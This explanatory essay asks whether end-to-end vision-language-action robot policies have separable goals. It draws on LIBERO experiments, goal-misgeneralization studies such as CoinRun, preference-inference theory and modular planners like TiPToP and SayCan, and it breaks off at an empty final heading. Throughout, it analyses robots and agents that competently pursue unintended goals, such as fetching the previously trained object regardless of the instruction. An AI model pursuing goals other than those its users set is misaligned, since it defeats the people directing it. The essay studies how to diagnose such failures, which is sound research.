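# Whether End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies Have Separable Goals to Diagnose

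## Vision-language-action policies and the question of their goals

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language network that can already caption pictures and answer questions about them, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The policy is end-to-end if the training covers everything from image to movement, with no hand-designed module in between.

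Such a policy can fail in a way that looks purposeful. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs new instructions in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a benchmark for simulated robot arms with instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" (*TGRPO*, 2025). In one set of trials, the new instruction named a different object from the one the policy had learned to handle in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, completed the requested task in 0.0% of these trials. In 97.6%, it completed the old task, grasping and delivering the object it had learned to handle.

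If a robot arm is told to fetch ketchup and delivers soup, the network may have misperceived one container as the other. Engineers would then need better cameras or more varied pictures of ketchup. The network may instead have held a false belief, for instance that the ketchup was already in the basket, and engineers would need to fix how the policy keeps track of past events. It may lack the skill to grip a ketchup bottle, in which case it needs demonstrations of that grip. Or its perception, beliefs and skills may all have been sound, and it pursued the wrong goal.

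A wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. If an engineer blames a lack of practice and records another hundred demonstrations in the same scene, most of them with soup, the new data will probably strengthen the arm's tendency to fetch soup.

Sometimes the cause is clearly a missing skill. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that went to the correct object and then lost control of it, as when a pen rolled off the table or a banana's centre of mass lay far from the point of contact. The cause is harder to identify in the soup case, but Fang and colleagues ran two checks that narrow it down. In one, they removed the old task's object from the scene and repeated the new instructions, in a set of trials about objects that had previously been background. Average success across three VLAs doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, so in a good share of the failures the policy had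 the skill and did not use it. For OpenVLA-OFT, success rose only to 14.4%, so a lack of skill probably contributed there too. The check does not rule out misperception, since a policy that confuses two objects also does better once one of them is gone.

The other check left the instruction empty. Over 50 trials with π0.5, a VLA described below, the grasps still clustered around the object of the old task. Confusion about what a word refers to cannot explain this, because the instruction contained no words. The scene itself seems to trigger a practised routine.

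It is less clear whether such a routine should be called a "wrong goal". The diagnosis is useful if the network has a separable goal, meaning an identifiable variable that an engineer could change to direct the same competent behaviour at a new target without altering perception or skill. A policy that maps images directly to movements might have no such variable. In that case, "it wanted the soup" would describe the behaviour without identifying anything to fix.

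### From pixels and words to movement

At each control step, a VLA receives one or more images, the instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints. It converts these inputs into tokens, the units the network processes, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image encoder cuts each image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. A tokenizer splits the instruction into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each. The instruction typically becomes a few dozen tokens, while the images become hundreds or thousands. Fang and colleagues give this imbalance as one reason the instruction can have little influence.

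The tokens then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a small network transforms the result. The word "ketchup" can therefore affect how the transformer processes the patches that show the bottle. The intermediate vectors are called activations. They are unlabeled, and no designer has set one aside to represent the target object. The policy computes an action from the final activations, the robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

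RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, outputs robot actions as text. Brohan and colleagues built it on vision-language models of up to 55 billion parameters and wrote each action as eight integers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first integer is a flag for ending the episode. The next three give the displacement of the robot's hand, the following three its rotation, and the last the opening of the gripper. Each of these seven values is assigned to one of 256 equal bins. The network generates the integers one after another, as it would the words of a caption, and during robot control the software blocks every token that is not a valid action. The largest version ran at one to three actions per second.

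RT-2 also provides early evidence for separable goals. The robot data contained no instructions like "move apple to 3", yet the 55-billion-parameter version succeeded 82% of the time on tasks that named numbers, icons and other symbols, compared with 16% for RT-1, an earlier policy without the web training. The motions stayed within the range of the demonstrations, so the words redirected a learned movement to targets that the robot data had never paired with it. The sample was small, at five runs per instruction, and the result does not show which part of the network did the redirecting.

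*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) dropped the text format. The policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a backbone called PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language network of 3 billion parameters. An action expert, a separate set of 300 million parameters, reads the backbone's internal state and generates 50 consecutive actions at once, called an action chunk. At the top control rate of 50 actions per second, one chunk covers a second of motion.

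The action expert works by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible movement. To train it, the designers take a recorded chunk $A$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape and blend the two into $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network sees the blend together with the observation $o$, meaning the images, the instruction and the joint positions. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement:

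$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left\| v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-(A-\epsilon)\right\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and the average is over recorded chunks, noise and values of $\tau$. Black and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, which would lead away from the movement under their own update rule. At run time the policy starts with fresh noise and takes ten steps, adding a tenth of the predicted direction at each step.

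If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that predicts a single best movement may average them and hit the obstacle. Flow matching can avoid this because it can represent both routes, and the starting noise determines which one the robot takes. It could also represent two different targets, so the robot might reach for different objects on different runs, even with the same scene and the same sentence.

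*π0.5* (2025) combines the two designs. Physical Intelligence first trained the network on discrete action tokens, which is faster, and then added an action expert for continuous movement. The company later formalised its method as "knowledge insulation", in which the action expert's training signal does not reach the backbone. π0.5 also generates an intermediate instruction. Given "put away the dishes", it might generate "pick up the plate", and the actions then depend on the observation and this shorter text, not directly on the original command. The version that experimenters download is often simpler. The one in Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* supports only the flow-matching output, because the developers did not release the subtask prediction.

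### What the training asks for

All of these policies learn by behaviour cloning, that is, by reproducing the actions in demonstrations. *π0.5* gives the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\ \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Minimizing this loss means taking a moment from the dataset $D$, with its observation $o_t$, its instruction $\ell$ and the chunk of actions $a_{t:t+H}$ that the human operator performed next, and adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ so that it gives those actions a higher probability. (The instruction is written separately from the observation here; the flow-matching formula included it in $o$.) RT-2's next-token training applies the same loss to action tokens, and in π0 the flow-matching loss serves the same purpose.

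The formula has no term for ketchup, baskets or success. If every demonstration in a scene moves the soup, a network that ignores $\ell$ can score as well as one that uses it.

A plain VLA therefore lacks several things that would make a goal easy to find. It has no written objective, receives no reward while it runs, and does not search through alternative plans. It also has no explicit world model, meaning a component that predicts what an action would lead to. π0.5 sends its target positions to simple feedback controllers, which drive the joints towards them without further trajectory planning or collision detection. π0 also has no memory in which to store beliefs, since its observation holds only the current images, the command and the joint angles. If it acts as though the ketchup were already in the basket, that "belief" must come from the current camera images or the trained weights.

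In LIBERO, by contrast, the simulator has a readable goal. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) specifies every task with logical statements such as In(A, B) or Open(X), and the simulation ends when all of them are true. The policy receives a sentence instead of these statements, and it trains on 50 human demonstrations per task.

Most of the experiments in the following sections use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls distinguishable only by position. In LIBERO-Object, it picks up a different object in each task and puts it down elsewhere. LIBERO-Long consists of longer tasks with several steps. LIBERO-Goal matters most for the question of goals. Its ten tasks share "the same workspace and object arrangement" (*Libra-VLA*, 2026), so only the instruction, not the starting image, indicates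 which task is wanted.

In tests by Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT still solved 98.2% of LIBERO-Object trials when it was given no instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, removing the instruction lowered its success rate from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a policy would score by performing the same one of the ten tasks every time. A high score on LIBERO-Object is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions. LIBERO-Goal provides better evidence, although the instruction might only select one of ten rehearsed routines. Similarly, Liu and colleagues had found that older, smaller networks performed no better when the full task description was encoded than when only a task number was.

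### Instruments for looking inside

Training may have produced a goal somewhere in a policy's activations even though the policy has no written objective. Researchers look for one mainly with linear probes, activation injection and sparse autoencoders.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on many episodes to predict some fact about each one, such as which object the instruction names, from the policy's activations. If the probe also works on new episodes, the activations carry that information, but the robot's movement may not depend on it. For example, a probe for the word "ketchup" could well succeed in a policy that fetches soup regardless of the instruction, because the word is part of the input.

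Activation injection directly tests whether a robot's behavior depends on particular activations. The experimenter records the network's activations while the arm fetches soup, then writes them over the activations during a ketchup episode. If the arm now turns to the soup, the overwritten activations helped determine where it went. But the recording also contains other information about the soup episode, including where the soup stood and how the arm was moving. If the arm repeats the old trajectory to an empty spot on the table, the injection has transferred only a movement, not a goal.

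A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at when a feature becomes active and give it a name, such as "gripper closed". The name is a guess until they strengthen or delete the feature and the robot's behavior supports it.

### Systems in 2026

Recent systems put more structure around the end-to-end network. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), published in April, a high-level policy supplies subtasks in words, and a lightweight world model can generate pictures of the state the robot should reach next. Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) presented a VLA alongside an "embodied reasoning" model for understanding physical scenes. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July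 successor, in which the reasoning model plans the steps, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done.

These additions give an engineer text to inspect. If the user asked for ketchup and the planner wrote "pick up the soup", the fault lies with the planner. If the planner wrote "pick up the ketchup" and the arm still brought soup, the fault lies in the VLA, and the cause could again be misperception, a false belief, a missing skill or a wrong goal.

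## What would make a goal separable from perception and skill

Suppose a red mug stands on a robot's left and a blue tumbler on its right. Someone asks for the blue cup, and the arm picks up the red mug. An engineer who suspects the robot had the wrong goal first has to decide what would count as a goal in a VLA, and people disagree about that. The answer determines whether the engineer should look for the goal in the robot's behaviour, look for it in the network's activations, or stop looking.

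### Where people locate the goal

An end-to-end policy may have no separable goal to find. Behaviour cloning produces a conditional distribution over actions, which *LangForce* (2026), a paper on training VLAs, writes as $\pi(a \mid v,\ell)$, where $v$ is the image and $\ell$ is the instruction. On this view, the full account of the mistake is that the network gave a high probability to leftward movements for that image and instruction. "It wanted the red one" is an interpretation that onlookers add. The notation can even express some faults that people would describe as wrong goals. *LangForce* contrasts $\pi(a \mid v,\ell)$ with $p(a \mid v)$, a policy that ignores the instruction, and neither formula has a term for a goal.

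*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as people, comes close to this position. It grants that current systems support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals and memory, but says that such descriptions assume nothing about the real nature of the system. It adds that a claim that an AI system really has intentions needs independent evidence.

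The overview relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work also supports a more generous view. Dennett described two strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the two stances to Dennett's own examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can pick strong moves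 without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. Like a VLA, the network goes from input to action without search, so the lack of a planner does not by itself rule out goals in Dennett's sense.

The sources disagree about whether the usefulness of describing a system in terms of goals shows that it really has them. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett avoids crediting thermometers with desires by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) responds to critics who accept goal talk as a handy heuristic but insist that AI systems are only mechanisms. It argues that, if one takes Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of the heuristic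 is itself good evidence that these systems are agents. According to the anthropomorphism overview, Dennett's stance has no such implication.

The engineer can leave this dispute open, because a goal in Dennett's sense may not correspond to any part of the network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about beliefs. On the intentional-stance view, an explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary, and a system that is well described as having beliefs may have no representation that researchers can easily access.

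A stricter view requires an internal part that functions as a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it predicts the outcomes of its possible behaviours and consistently selects those whose outcomes it favours. The paper's clear example is PlaNet, a 2018 system with three learned models. One represents the current state, one predicts the next state after an action, and one predicts the reward. To act, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the totals to refine its plan. An engineer could replace the reward model without changing the other two.

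Repairing the wrong part of such a system can backfire. If PlaNet's reward model is biased, improving its model of how the world responds will make it pursue the wrong outcome more competently. A plain VLA has no separate reward model to inspect. Ngo and colleagues allow that a single network could represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, but they say it is an open question how much existing networks do this.

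Their definition is stricter than diagnosis requires. A VLA might contain a variable that determines which cup the arm goes to but doesn't predict any outcome. An engineer could still use that variable to correct the robot.

All of this can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a language model uses its abilities towards a given goal. The researchers infer those abilities from subtasks, so that a model does not score low merely for being weak. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the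 model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key clearly influenced the model but was not quite a goal, so a yes-or-no answer would describe this case badly.

Both studies measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, not how separable the goal is from the rest of the network. But separability could also be a matter of degree. A given change to a VLA's activations might redirect the arm in nearly every kitchen, or only in the kitchen where it was first tested.

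### What behaviour leaves open

Observing an agent's behavior without looking inside it cannot reveal its goal, however much we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about machines that infer what humans want, but the argument applies to anything with a policy.

A policy $\pi$ gives an action for every state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the system's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only $\pi$, so any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$ fits the evidence.

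Now take the negative of a planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. It does with $R$ what the original planner would do with the opposite of $R$. Take also a fixed planner $p_\pi$, which ignores its input and returns $\pi$ for every reward function, including the one that is zero everywhere. Then

$$p(R)=\pi,\qquad (-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi,\qquad p_\pi(0)=\pi .$$

In the cup example, let $R$ be 1 for taking the mug and 0 for taking the tumbler, and let $p$ pick the action with the highest immediate reward. The robot takes the mug. If we negate both the reward and the planner, the mug is worth −1 and the tumbler 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward, which is again the mug. The fixed planner takes the mug in this scene whatever the reward is. So the robot may like the mug and act sensibly, dislike the mug and reliably act against that preference,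 or take the mug out of habit and have no preferences at all.

More observation does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Flipping two signs takes a few extra symbols, so $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ are about equally simple. The fixed planner with zero reward takes little more than a description of the policy, and no pair that fits can be much simpler, since every such pair can generate the policy. These comparisons assume a programming language without special shortcuts for particular pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the pair a person would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones.

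"A habit with zero reward" is a fair summary of how a cloned robot policy was trained, though it sounds like a logician's trick when applied to a human. The fixed planner expresses mathematically the view that there is only a conditional distribution over actions, and no amount of watching the robot can refute that view.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives, although the theorem applies to them too. People must therefore share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot have derived these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would let an algorithm infer the rest from data. With a robot, the engineer can reasonably rule out $(-p,-R)$ by assuming that training did not produce a planner that systematically defeats itself.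 The habit is harder to rule out, because behaviour cloning could easily have produced one.

A policy's internals can help identify its goal when its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. They write a short program for each motive. In the first, Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. In the second, she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls if she will probably lose. Both programs output "call", but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. This works only if variables with names like "card estimate" mean what they appear to mean. A VLA's activations have no names, so an experimenter has to change them to establish what they do.

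Suppose the experimenter finds a variable that seems to hold $R$ and overwrites it with an $R'$ that favours the tumbler. A goal-directed planner now computes $p(R')$ and the arm goes to the tumbler, while with the fixed planner it still goes to the mug. Intervention can therefore separate a goal from a habit, which observation could not do. It still cannot separate $(p,R)$ from $(-p,-R)$, because the two agree for every value the variable might take. This need not matter to the engineer, since the same overwrite makes the arm fetch the tumbler in both cases.

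Armstrong and Mindermann give another, more troublesome degenerate pair, which combines the greedy planner with a reward function $R_\pi$. This function assigns 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The "goal" is then a table of the policy's actions. An experimenter who edits one row can redirect the robot in one scene, but its behavior in other scenes will not change.

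### Competent failure and plain failure

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) approached the problem through behaviour, using networks trained by trial and error for a reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it every time it got there (114 trials). "Move right" therefore describes the behaviour better than "go to the wall".

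They call this goal misgeneralization. A policy undergoes it if, in a situation unlike its training, it earns little reward and yet its behaviour looks more like that of an agent than that of a device. The distinction comes from *Agents and Devices*. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is something whose actions approximately maximise some reward function. For a path $\tau$, Langosco and colleagues average the probability of the path over many possible goals to get $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and over many possible input-output rules to get $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

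$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} .$$

Orseau and colleagues had tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. They compared two explanations of each path, an agent whose goal was one of the balloons and a device that reacted only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Their method classified a path straight to the magenta balloon as an agent's. It classified a path along the walls as a device's, because "turn right at a wall" predicts that path better than any of the four goals, although an onlooker might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". A path could be somewhat inefficient and still be classified as an agent's, as was a 66-step route to the blue balloon when 36 steps would have sufficed.

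Langosco and colleagues used a similar grid to check that their definition separates wrong goals from missing skills. One set of paths led from random starting points to where the goal had been during training, although the goal had moved. The formula gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Another set imitated a policy that had memorised a single route. From a new starting point, this policy moved at random and followed the memorised route only if it happened to cross it. The formula gave these paths a probability of 0.0674. The result is encouraging but modest, because the researchers generated all the paths with hand-written rules rather than a trained network.

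The test can recognise a goal only in a system competent enough to pursue it. Each step that brings the system no closer to any candidate goal lowers $p_{\text{agt}}$. If a robot is trying to reach the mug but fumbles badly enough, its path fits no goal well, and the formula classifies it as a device. A low score may therefore mean that the robot had no goal, or that it had one but lacked the skill to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues accordingly list robust capabilities, which require varied training, as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization. Without such variety, they write, networks tend to memorise action sequences. This is a concern for VLAs trained on each task in nearly the same scene.

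Researchers can reduce the problem by testing the skill separately, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does with subtasks. In the cup example, they would put the tumbler alone on the table and ask for it. Arghal and colleagues raise the related concern that, in purely behavioural measures, consistent failure may only reflect limited ability. They also probe what the model represents about the maze.

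The formula is hard to apply to a robot arm for two further reasons. First, Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing a sensible list of possible goals is hard and that the computation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. Second, a cloned policy never received a reward, so "earns little reward" must be replaced with "fails the task", as judged by a person or by a simulator such as LIBERO's.

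### Three tests for a separable goal

The arguments so far suggest a working criterion for any variable that an experimenter can change, such as a pattern of activations, a line of intermediate text or the instruction itself. The variable is a separable goal to the extent that it passes three tests.

- Redirection: changing the variable changes the target that the robot goes for.
- Transfer: the same kind of change works in new scenes, with objects in new places.
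- Preserved competence: the robot completes the new task.

A fixed habit fails the redirection test because it has no setting for the target. The same habit written as a table of rewards can pass in one scene but fails the transfer test. So does a recorded movement that an experimenter has injected into the network. The competence test keeps engineers from mistaking damage for a changed goal. Scrambling enough activations will stop any robot from picking up the mug, but this is evidence about goals only if the robot then picks up the tumbler. If it doesn't, the engineer has to check whether it could ever lift a tumbler.

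A perceptual variable can slip through all three. Suppose the experimenter has unknowingly changed the colour that the network perceives each cup to have. The arm turns from the mug to the tumbler and lifts it, and the trick works in other kitchens too. A control can catch this. The experimenter keeps the change in place and varies the instruction. If the variable held the target, the arm should go to the tumbler whatever the sentence says. If it held the perceived colours, the arm's choice will still depend on which colour the user names. (When the variable is the instruction itself, the control does not apply, but nobody would mistake the instruction for a percept.)

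Each test yields a success rate, so the result is a matter of degree. Like Ngo and colleagues' account, the criterion requires a variable with a causal role, but it does not require the network to predict outcomes. It is also compatible with Dennett's view, because a robot could fail all three tests and still be easiest to predict by treating it as something that wants red mugs.

### Two cups

The engineer can learn a lot by rearranging the objects on the table before examining the network's internals, but each explanation must be precise enough to predict what the robot will do. Misperception here means that the network mistakes red for blue and blue for red, then reaches for whatever it sees as the colour the user named. Replay means that it repeats a practised reach to the left, whatever object is there. "Wrong goal" needs two versions because the robot took a red mug, so its goal could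 have been a red object or a mug.

The training data may not determine which version applies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, although both had predicted the reward equally well during training.

The table shows which object each explanation predicts the robot will take. In the original scene, the red mug is on the left, the blue tumbler is on the right, and the request is for the blue cup. All four explanations predict that the robot will take the red mug.

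| Explanation | Cups swapped, user asks for blue | Colours exchanged, user asks for blue | Original scene, user asks for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | red mug | red tumbler | blue tumbler |
| Wrong goal: anything red | red mug | red tumbler | red mug |
| Wrong goal: the mug | red mug | blue mug | red mug |
| Replay of the reach to the left | blue tumbler | blue mug | red mug |

Swapping the cups identifies replay but cannot distinguish misperception from either wrong goal. Recolouring them cannot distinguish misperception from the goal of taking red things, or replay from the goal of taking the mug, but it does separate the first pair from the second. Renaming the target identifies misperception but cannot distinguish either wrong goal from replay. All three changes are needed to give each explanation a distinct pattern of results.

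A success rate would mislead the engineer. The replaying robot brings the requested cup in all three new trials because that cup happens to be on the left each time. The robot that confuses the colours fails every time, although it is the only one of the four that uses the instruction.

Some explanations cannot be told apart even after all three changes. A network that sees colours correctly but swaps the words "red" and "blue" will behave exactly like one that sees red as blue and blue as red. So will a robot that goes for whichever colour the user did not name, a relative of Armstrong and Mindermann's pair with both signs reversed. Adding a green cup and asking for it would identify this last robot, which should avoid green, but it would not distinguish swapped words from swapped colours. To do that, the engineer would have to intervene inside the network, for instance by correcting the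 activations that come from the word "blue" while leaving those from the image alone.

Another form of misperception is failing to tell the two colours apart. A network with this problem might take either cup in any trial. Asking for "the tumbler" helps identify it. If the arm then reliably goes to the right object, the robot can follow an instruction and lift a tumbler, so the fault probably lies in how it handles colour.

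A robot that seems to be replaying a memorised movement might instead be pursuing the left-hand place as a target, much as paths in Langosco and colleagues' grid led to the goal's old position. Both explanations predict the same cup in every cell of the table. Starting the arm from an unfamiliar position would separate them, because a robot pursuing the place should find its way there, while a memorised movement should end somewhere else.

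The hardest distinction to draw from behavior alone is between a goal of taking red things and a large collection of habits, each triggered by the sight of something red in a familiar setting. Another habit might explain the behavior in each new scene, so the engineer needs to find the internal variable that represents the goal. If one change to the activations makes the arm reach for and pick up blue cups on unfamiliar tables, a collection of separate habits becomes a poor explanation. If the engineer has to find a new change for every table, the policy probably has only habits.

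## Modular robot systems with a language-model planner

In a modular system, unlike in a VLA, separate programs handle perception, planning and control, and they pass each other messages that a person can read. At least one of those messages names the target. If the robot fetches the wrong cup, an engineer can check the log to see which cup the planner specified.

### One instruction from camera to motor

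*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" through a modular system of the same name. The table holds two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers, several similar-looking snacks and a Sprite can that blocks access to the left packet.

The robot takes one stereo picture with the camera on its wrist. One network estimates how far away each pixel is, and another proposes grasps. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind, receives the picture and the instruction and returns a labelled box for each object. If it labels the Goldfish packet as peanut butter crackers, the engineer can see the misperception in the label. The system then builds a 3D model of the scene and takes no more pictures. If someone moves a tray afterwards, the 3D model is out of date, and the engineer can detect this false belief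 by comparing the 3D model with a new picture.

In the same reply, Gemini writes the goal as a logical formula:

$$\text{On}(\text{crackers}_{\text{right}},\text{tray}_{\text{right}})\wedge\text{On}(\text{crackers}_{\text{left}},\text{tray}_{\text{left}})$$

If the labels are correct but the formula puts both packets on one tray, Gemini has misread the instruction. LIBERO's simulator uses similar formulas to judge success, but in TiPToP the robot acts on them.

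Next, a planner searches the skill library for a sequence of skills that would make the formula true. Each skill is a template with blanks, such as a "pick" with the grasp still open. The shortest sequence moves only the two packets, but the planner cannot fill in its blanks because the can obstructs every grasp on the left packet, so it uses a longer sequence that moves the can first. The engineer can check this sequence for missing or misplaced steps. In an example from *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026), a planner was asked to take the cola from the table and pass it to the user. It wrote Navigation(dining_table), DetectObject(cola), Grasp(cola), Pass(). It left out the trip back to the user, so the robot would have released the cola at the table.

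The last message in TiPToP is a trajectory, a list of joint positions, speeds and gripper commands. The controller normally keeps the gripper within 5 mm of this trajectory, so a larger deviation points to a controller fault. If the arm reaches the planned position but the gripper closes without catching the object, the fault lies in the grasp or the estimated shape of the object.

The system's design almost guarantees that the goal formula passes the three tests for a separable goal. The planner works on whatever formula it receives, so an engineer can redirect the arm by replacing "crackers" with "Goldfish". The change succeeds on any table where Gemini finds the Goldfish and the arm can grip the packet.

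Shen and colleagues ran 173 trials on their own robot and traced each of the 55 failures to a part of the system. In 31, the robot missed the object or lost its grip. Another 13 came from wrong 3D shapes, such as a banana modelled without its hollow curve. Gemini misdetected objects in 6, and the planner ran out of time in 5. They attributed none of the failures to a wrong goal formula.

They call this kind of tracing difficult for an end-to-end policy. In a separate comparison, TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials. π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations, succeeded in 55, although it did better than TiPToP on simple tasks (27 of 40, against 22). π0.5-DROID failed all five times when it had to put a fish in a box with other objects nearby. It outputs only movements, so the log cannot show which object it was heading for.

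### SayCan and its two probabilities

SayCan, a system from Google, was an early attempt to use a language model as the planner. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, a fixed list of skills with short descriptions such as "find a sponge". The software uses PaLM to calculate how probable each description is as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far, instead of having PaLM write the plan freely.

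PaLM sees no camera images, so it cannot tell whether a skill is possible at the moment. For skills such as picking things up, a second network estimates this from the image. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so the reward it predicts is roughly the probability of success. The robot executes the skill with the highest product:

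$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi)\;p(\ell_\pi\mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the current state, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task. The software then adds the chosen description to PaLM's prompt and repeats the procedure until it selects "done".

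The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes a case in which PaLM ranked "pick up the sponge" highest although the robot could not yet do so. The table shows a similar choice with invented numbers. The user has spilled a drink, the sponge is 5 metres away, and an apple is in front of the robot.

| Skill | Probability that it helps (PaLM) | Probability that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
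| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The success probabilities follow the paper's rules. For picking things up, the software treats a network output of 0.2 or less as 0 and an output of 0.5 or more as 1, and scales linearly in between. An output of 0.23 for the sponge therefore becomes (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.10. "Done" always gets 0.10. For "find a sponge", the table assumes that the probability falls linearly with distance and reaches 0 at 100 metres. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the distance and would always give 1.)

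With these numbers, the robot goes to find the sponge. Suppose it picks up the apple instead. If the log shows that PaLM gave the apple 0.60, for a product of 0.54, then the planner's estimate of what the user wanted was wrong, which is a goal error. But the robot can also pick up the apple when PaLM's scores are right. Suppose it has reached the sponge and PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.80, but the value network wrongly outputs 0.15, which the software turns into 0. The software also rules out "find a sponge" because the robot has just done that, so the apple wins with 0.018. Someone watching the robot would see the same mistake in both cases, but could tell from the log which number caused it.

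The separation is imperfect. A low success probability may mean that the robot can't grip the sponge or that the network didn't recognise it in the image, so this number mixes capability with perception. PaLM's score also depends on more than the user's request. Ahn and colleagues found that if every example in the prompt is about apples, the scores for apples become unreliable, and that even writing "a" in place of "an" can cause problems.

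Human raters judged the system's plans and the robot's performance separately on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were valid and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. PaLM caused 65% of the planning errors and the success estimates caused 35%, so errors from PaLM affected about 10% of all tasks and errors from the success estimates about 6%. Another 10% of tasks failed despite a valid plan. In a real kitchen, valid plans fell only to 81% but completed tasks fell to 60%, so the change of kitchen mainly affected how well the robot carried out its skills.

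### Finding the first error in a long task

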